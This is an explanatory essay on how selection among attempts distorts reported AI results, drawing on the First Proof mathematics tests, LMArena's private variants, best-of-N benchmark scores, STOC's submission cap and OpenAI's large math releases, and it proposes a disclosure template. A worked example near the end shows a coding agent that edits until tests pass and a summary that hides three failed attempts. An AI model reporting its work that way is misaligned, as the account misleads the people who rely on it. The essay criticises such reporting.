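On 5 February 2026, 11 mathematicians published ten problems from their own research. They posted their unpublished solutions in encrypted form and unlocked them nine days later. In *First Proof* (2026), they explained that nobody yet knew how well AI could solve research problems "without an expert in the loop". The rules barred human mathematical input, but entrants ran their own systems, and nobody formally graded the answers.

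When the organisers tried language models themselves, they got a confident proof of every problem, but only two were correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. OpenAI entered an unreleased model that was still in training. The company first thought six of its ten proofs were probably correct, then concluded that its proof of problem 2 was wrong, which left five.

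OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that staff sometimes suggested the model retry strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts. After feedback from experts, they asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. They also passed work between the model and ChatGPT for checking, formatting and style. For some problems, they presented "the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgment". OpenAI acknowledged that the process was not as clean as a properly controlled evaluation should be.

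The model also changed during the test. One of its developers said that it first solved problems 9 and 10, then at least three more as training continued, including problem 6 and, two days later, problem 4. The five proofs therefore came from several versions of the model, and the announcement doesn't say how many of the problems the last version could solve.

Picking the best of a few attempts can make a large difference. Suppose a model has a 16% chance of proving any given problem in one attempt. With four attempts per problem and a person who always recognises a correct proof, it would solve five out of ten problems on average. OpenAI did not say how many "a few" was, or for which problems it chose among several attempts, so a reader cannot do this calculation for the real result. The mistake on problem 2 also shows that the people judging the proofs could be wrong.

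Still, OpenAI disclosed more than many publishers do. It released an attempt at each of the ten problems, including the failures, and later added examples of its prompts. This supports the claim that the model can sometimes prove such results with expert help, but not a claim about how often it succeeds without that help.

### What the second batch changed

Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that organiser Lauren Williams and her colleagues had found it hard to tell how much of the work in February was the AI's own. For the second batch, they ran every system themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules.

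1. Each system had to use publicly available models, and its developers had to let First Proof publish the code, logs and answers.
2. The system received ten new problems, each with a human proof of at most eight pages, and had 24 hours to return its answers without further interaction.
3. The organisers replaced the systems' names with random animal names. Two or three experts then judged each answer as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected.
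4. An editorial board combined the experts' reports into one decision.

The table counts the first two grades as correct.

| System | Correct answers out of 10 | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| A: ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus | 6 | $3,186 |
| B: Moonshot, from UCLA | 5 | $4,799 |
| C: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, one prompt per problem | 5 | $117 |
| D: Momus, from Princeton | 1 | $1,014 (estimated) |

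Seven of the ten problems received a correct answer from at least one system. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey whose authors include nine people behind system B, rightly warns that this is not a 70% score for any one system. To get seven correct answers, a user would have to run system A and either B or C, then have an expert pick the correct proof whenever the two systems' answers differed. The figure therefore assumes a selection step that takes a lot of expert work.

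The redesign removed several selection effects and left others.

| Selection effect | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| People pick the best answer | OpenAI did so for some problems | Removed, because the organisers ran the systems |
| People steer the model or repair its proofs | Hard to rule out | Nearly ruled out, because nobody could intervene during a run |
| Entrants hide poor results | Possible | Removed for admitted systems, because First Proof published every answer |
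| Developers decide whether to enter | Present | Still present |
| Organisers screen the problems against AI models | Present | Still present |
| Software picks among drafts | Hard to inspect | Still present, but with public code and logs |

The screening makes the problems harder for AI than a random sample of research problems. Before choosing the ten, the organisers had contributors try their problems on several models, with a 30-minute limit, and none of the models solved any of the final ten. The organisers also dropped two candidate problems at this stage. Gilbert, a contributor, recalls in *First Proof, Second Proof* that one colleague found his problem solvable once he had phrased it suitably.

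Screening can also affect some entrants more than others. System D relied on Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models that had failed on these problems. The other three systems mainly used GPT-5.5 Pro, which the organisers had not tried because its provider did not offer it under the required privacy terms. The organisers had tried GPT-5.5 at lower settings, so the screening may have disadvantaged those three systems a little too. Screening probably doesn't explain most of system D's low score, since the system's developers reported technical faults that had corrupted parts of the run.

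Problem 6 shows how much a single retry can matter. System A returned nothing because of repeated errors at OpenAI's service. System C produced its answer in a separate retry, and the referees judged that answer essentially flawless. Abouzaid and colleagues disclose both facts and think A would plausibly have solved the problem too. If the two systems had been treated equally, A might have scored seven, or C might have scored four.

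### Selection inside the competing systems

Systems A, B and D were *harnesses*, programs that call AI models many times and have them check or improve each other's work. In system A, an "advisory council" of chatbots from three companies vetted ChatGPT's answers (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*). The one-shot rule therefore allowed each system only one submission per problem, but a system could produce several drafts before submitting.

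This is a fair way to test a harness, because its internal selection is part of the product. But A's score of six does not measure the underlying model. System A's spending gives a rough idea of how much work it did internally. It spent $36 on problem 9, which it solved, and $951 on problem 4, which it did not. Outsiders can use the published code and logs to investigate how it used the money. A single query to a commercial model is harder to inspect, because the provider could generate and compare several drafts before returning one.

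Publishing the failures also provided material for testing automatic proof graders. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used the answers and the referees' reports to build a test from 13 flawed proofs and three correct ones, all of which the referees agreed on. Anyone who wants to check an AI judge needs examples like these, and a publisher who releases only successes can't supply them.

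The third batch, in October 2026, kept the one-shot rule, according to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026). It also introduced negative scores, so that returning nothing would score better than returning a wrong proof. *From Solvers to Research* notes that this makes the burden of reading incorrect proofs part of the evaluation. The scale ran from −1 to 1, and 0.5 or more counted as correct. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege, an entry from Anthropic, declined to answer five problems and got three of the other five right. Readers need both the score out of ten and the score out of five to see how many problems Siege declined and how often its answers were correct.

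ProofCouncil solved nine problems for $1,888, and GPT-6 Astra, the model it mainly relied on, solved seven for $36. Each solved two more problems than in the previous batch, according to the press release from First Proof (2026), but ProofCouncil improved by three according to the editorial decisions of the second batch. Neither figure measures progress cleanly, because the problems and the scoring rules changed.

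### Private variants and parallel attempts

Selection can also happen before anyone publishes a score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines this practice on LMArena, a website that ranks models by visitors' votes. LMArena let companies test several unreleased variants of a model and release the one they preferred, while the other variants' scores stayed private. The researchers found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4. They also submitted two identical copies of another model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies that tested the most variants.

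LMArena replied that it had published information about pre-release testing since March 2024 and that any company could submit more models. It disputed the study's analysis and argued that publishing scores for models the public could not use made no sense.

If one variant really is more popular, releasing it improves the company's product, and the higher score is deserved. But part of the winner's lead may be luck (the winner's curse). If 27 variants were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the top-rated one would appear about 20 points better than it was. Counting only votes cast after the choice would remove this bias. The leaderboard could also show how many variants were tested without revealing their scores, which would largely answer LMArena's objection.

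A reported score must also come from the released model. Llama 4 Maverick's high rating came from an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, not from the version people could download. LMArena said in April 2025 that Meta should have made this clearer.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports the model's scores with and without selection on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. The model, which has since been superseded, solved 77.2% of the problems without selection, averaged over ten trials. For the score with selection, Anthropic generated several attempts in parallel, discarded patches that broke the visible tests, and had an internal scoring model pick one of the rest. This raised the score to 82.0%, reducing failures by about a fifth.

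Giving both scores is good practice, because a customer who makes one attempt should expect a result closer to the first. Anthropic also said that the selection used no information from the hidden tests. But it did not give the number of attempts or their cost. Customers also could not use the internal scoring model, so they could not reproduce the 82.0% or work out whether the improvement was worth paying for.

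### A cap on submissions

Some institutions limit the number of submissions instead of relying only on disclosure. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, allows each author at most five submissions for 2027. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its programme committee attributes the limit to AI making it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

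A cap also gives weak papers fewer chances to be accepted, as it does with resubmitted patches. However, the cap has not kept total submissions down. The conference's public list showed 1,665 in November 2026, compared with about 800 at earlier editions.

A cap on submissions does not limit how many drafts an author generates. An author could generate 100 papers, have an AI judge rank them, and submit the top five, so reviewers would see only papers that already look good to an AI. The video helps because it tests whether the author understands the paper, which the judge probably did not select for. The conference could learn more by also asking how many drafts the author discarded.

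### A short disclosure statement

A useful statement answers five questions, and most selection steps need only a sentence for each.

> We generated [number] candidates for this task, and [number] finished. [Person, test or model] selected this one by [exact criterion], which we fixed [before or after] seeing the candidates. People contributed [hints, corrections, edits or nothing]. Readers [can inspect the rejected candidates at (place) until (date), or cannot inspect them because (reason)].

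For the login repair, a good version might look like this:

> The coding agent made four attempts at this repair, and all four finished. It tested 12 versions of the code along the way. A second AI model selected attempt 3 using an instruction we had set beforehand: "Which patch best removes the cause of the failure?" Nobody gave the agent hints or edited the patch. The three rejected patches will stay in the project archive until the end of June.

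A poor version describes the same result:

> Our AI agent found and fixed the cause of the login failure. The fix passed all our tests, an evaluation by a second AI model and a human review.

The poor version is misleading even though every statement in it is true. The agent kept editing until the tests passed, and the second model's evaluation was how the output was selected, so neither the test results nor the evaluation is independent confirmation, though both appear to be. Only the human review came after the choice. The poor version also makes the agent look reliable, although three of its four attempts left the cause in place. Readers can't discover this from the finished text, just as they may not be able to detect selective reporting in a paper written by an AI research system.

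If nobody counted the candidates, the publisher should disclose that rather than guess a precise number, for example by writing "at least six; we did not log the ones we stopped". A publisher who can't release the rejected candidates because they contain private data can still give their number and describe their main faults. When the result is a benchmark score, the publisher should also report the score for a single attempt.

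A company that reports "best of 40" may look worse than a competitor that did the same but didn't report it, so a voluntary rule tends to put honest companies at a disadvantage. Test organisers can avoid this by requiring every entrant to answer the same five questions as a condition of publishing its score. First Proof goes further, with a rule that it may publish all code, logs and answers.

### When the count does not matter, and when it does

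Someone who regenerates a dinner invitation three times and then rewrites it doesn't need to disclose this. Disclosure is also unnecessary when readers care only about the output and can check everything they need to. The clearest example is a formal proof, once a mathematician has confirmed that the formal statement matches the original problem.

The count matters again when someone uses the proof as evidence about the system. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on hundreds of open problems. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that, according to the company, most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent, so there was apparently little selection among attempts at the same problem. But there was a lot of selection among problems. *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (TechSpot,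 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the release covers 372, or about 9%.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) adds that OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved. By that count, only about 6% of the problems attempted were fully solved. A mathematician who saw only the released proofs might expect a much higher success rate, so OpenAI was right to publish the number attempted.

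The total number of problems attempted also affects how far a reader should trust each result that lacks a formal proof. Suppose a model attempts 4,000 problems and solves 350. If an automatic grader passes all the correct solutions and just 1% of the wrong ones, it passes about 37 wrong ones, nearly a tenth of everything it accepts. These figures are invented, but any large release carries this risk. When Leech and colleagues wrote, 42% of OpenAI's results had a complete formal proof. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

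A week before the release, an advisory group of mathematicians published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), drawing on more than 600 survey replies. The group asks AI companies to disclose the model, the prompts, the time taken and the estimated cost of each result. For large releases, it also asks how they chose the problems and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it drew on this advice. It published the number of problems attempted and an average computing cost, equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. But it gave prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, so readers can't examine how it obtained the others.

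The reported cost of an output needs to include every candidate, even when the output is certain to be correct. *Par for the Proof* (2026) describes an AI system that shortens existing formal proofs, and reports how many candidates the system evaluated for each problem and what they cost, including retries, failed turns and discards. One proof shrank from length 224 to 62 after 191 candidates, at a total cost of $2.82. Reporting only the average cost per candidate, about 1.5 cents, as the cost of the winner would badly mislead anyone planning to shorten their own proof.
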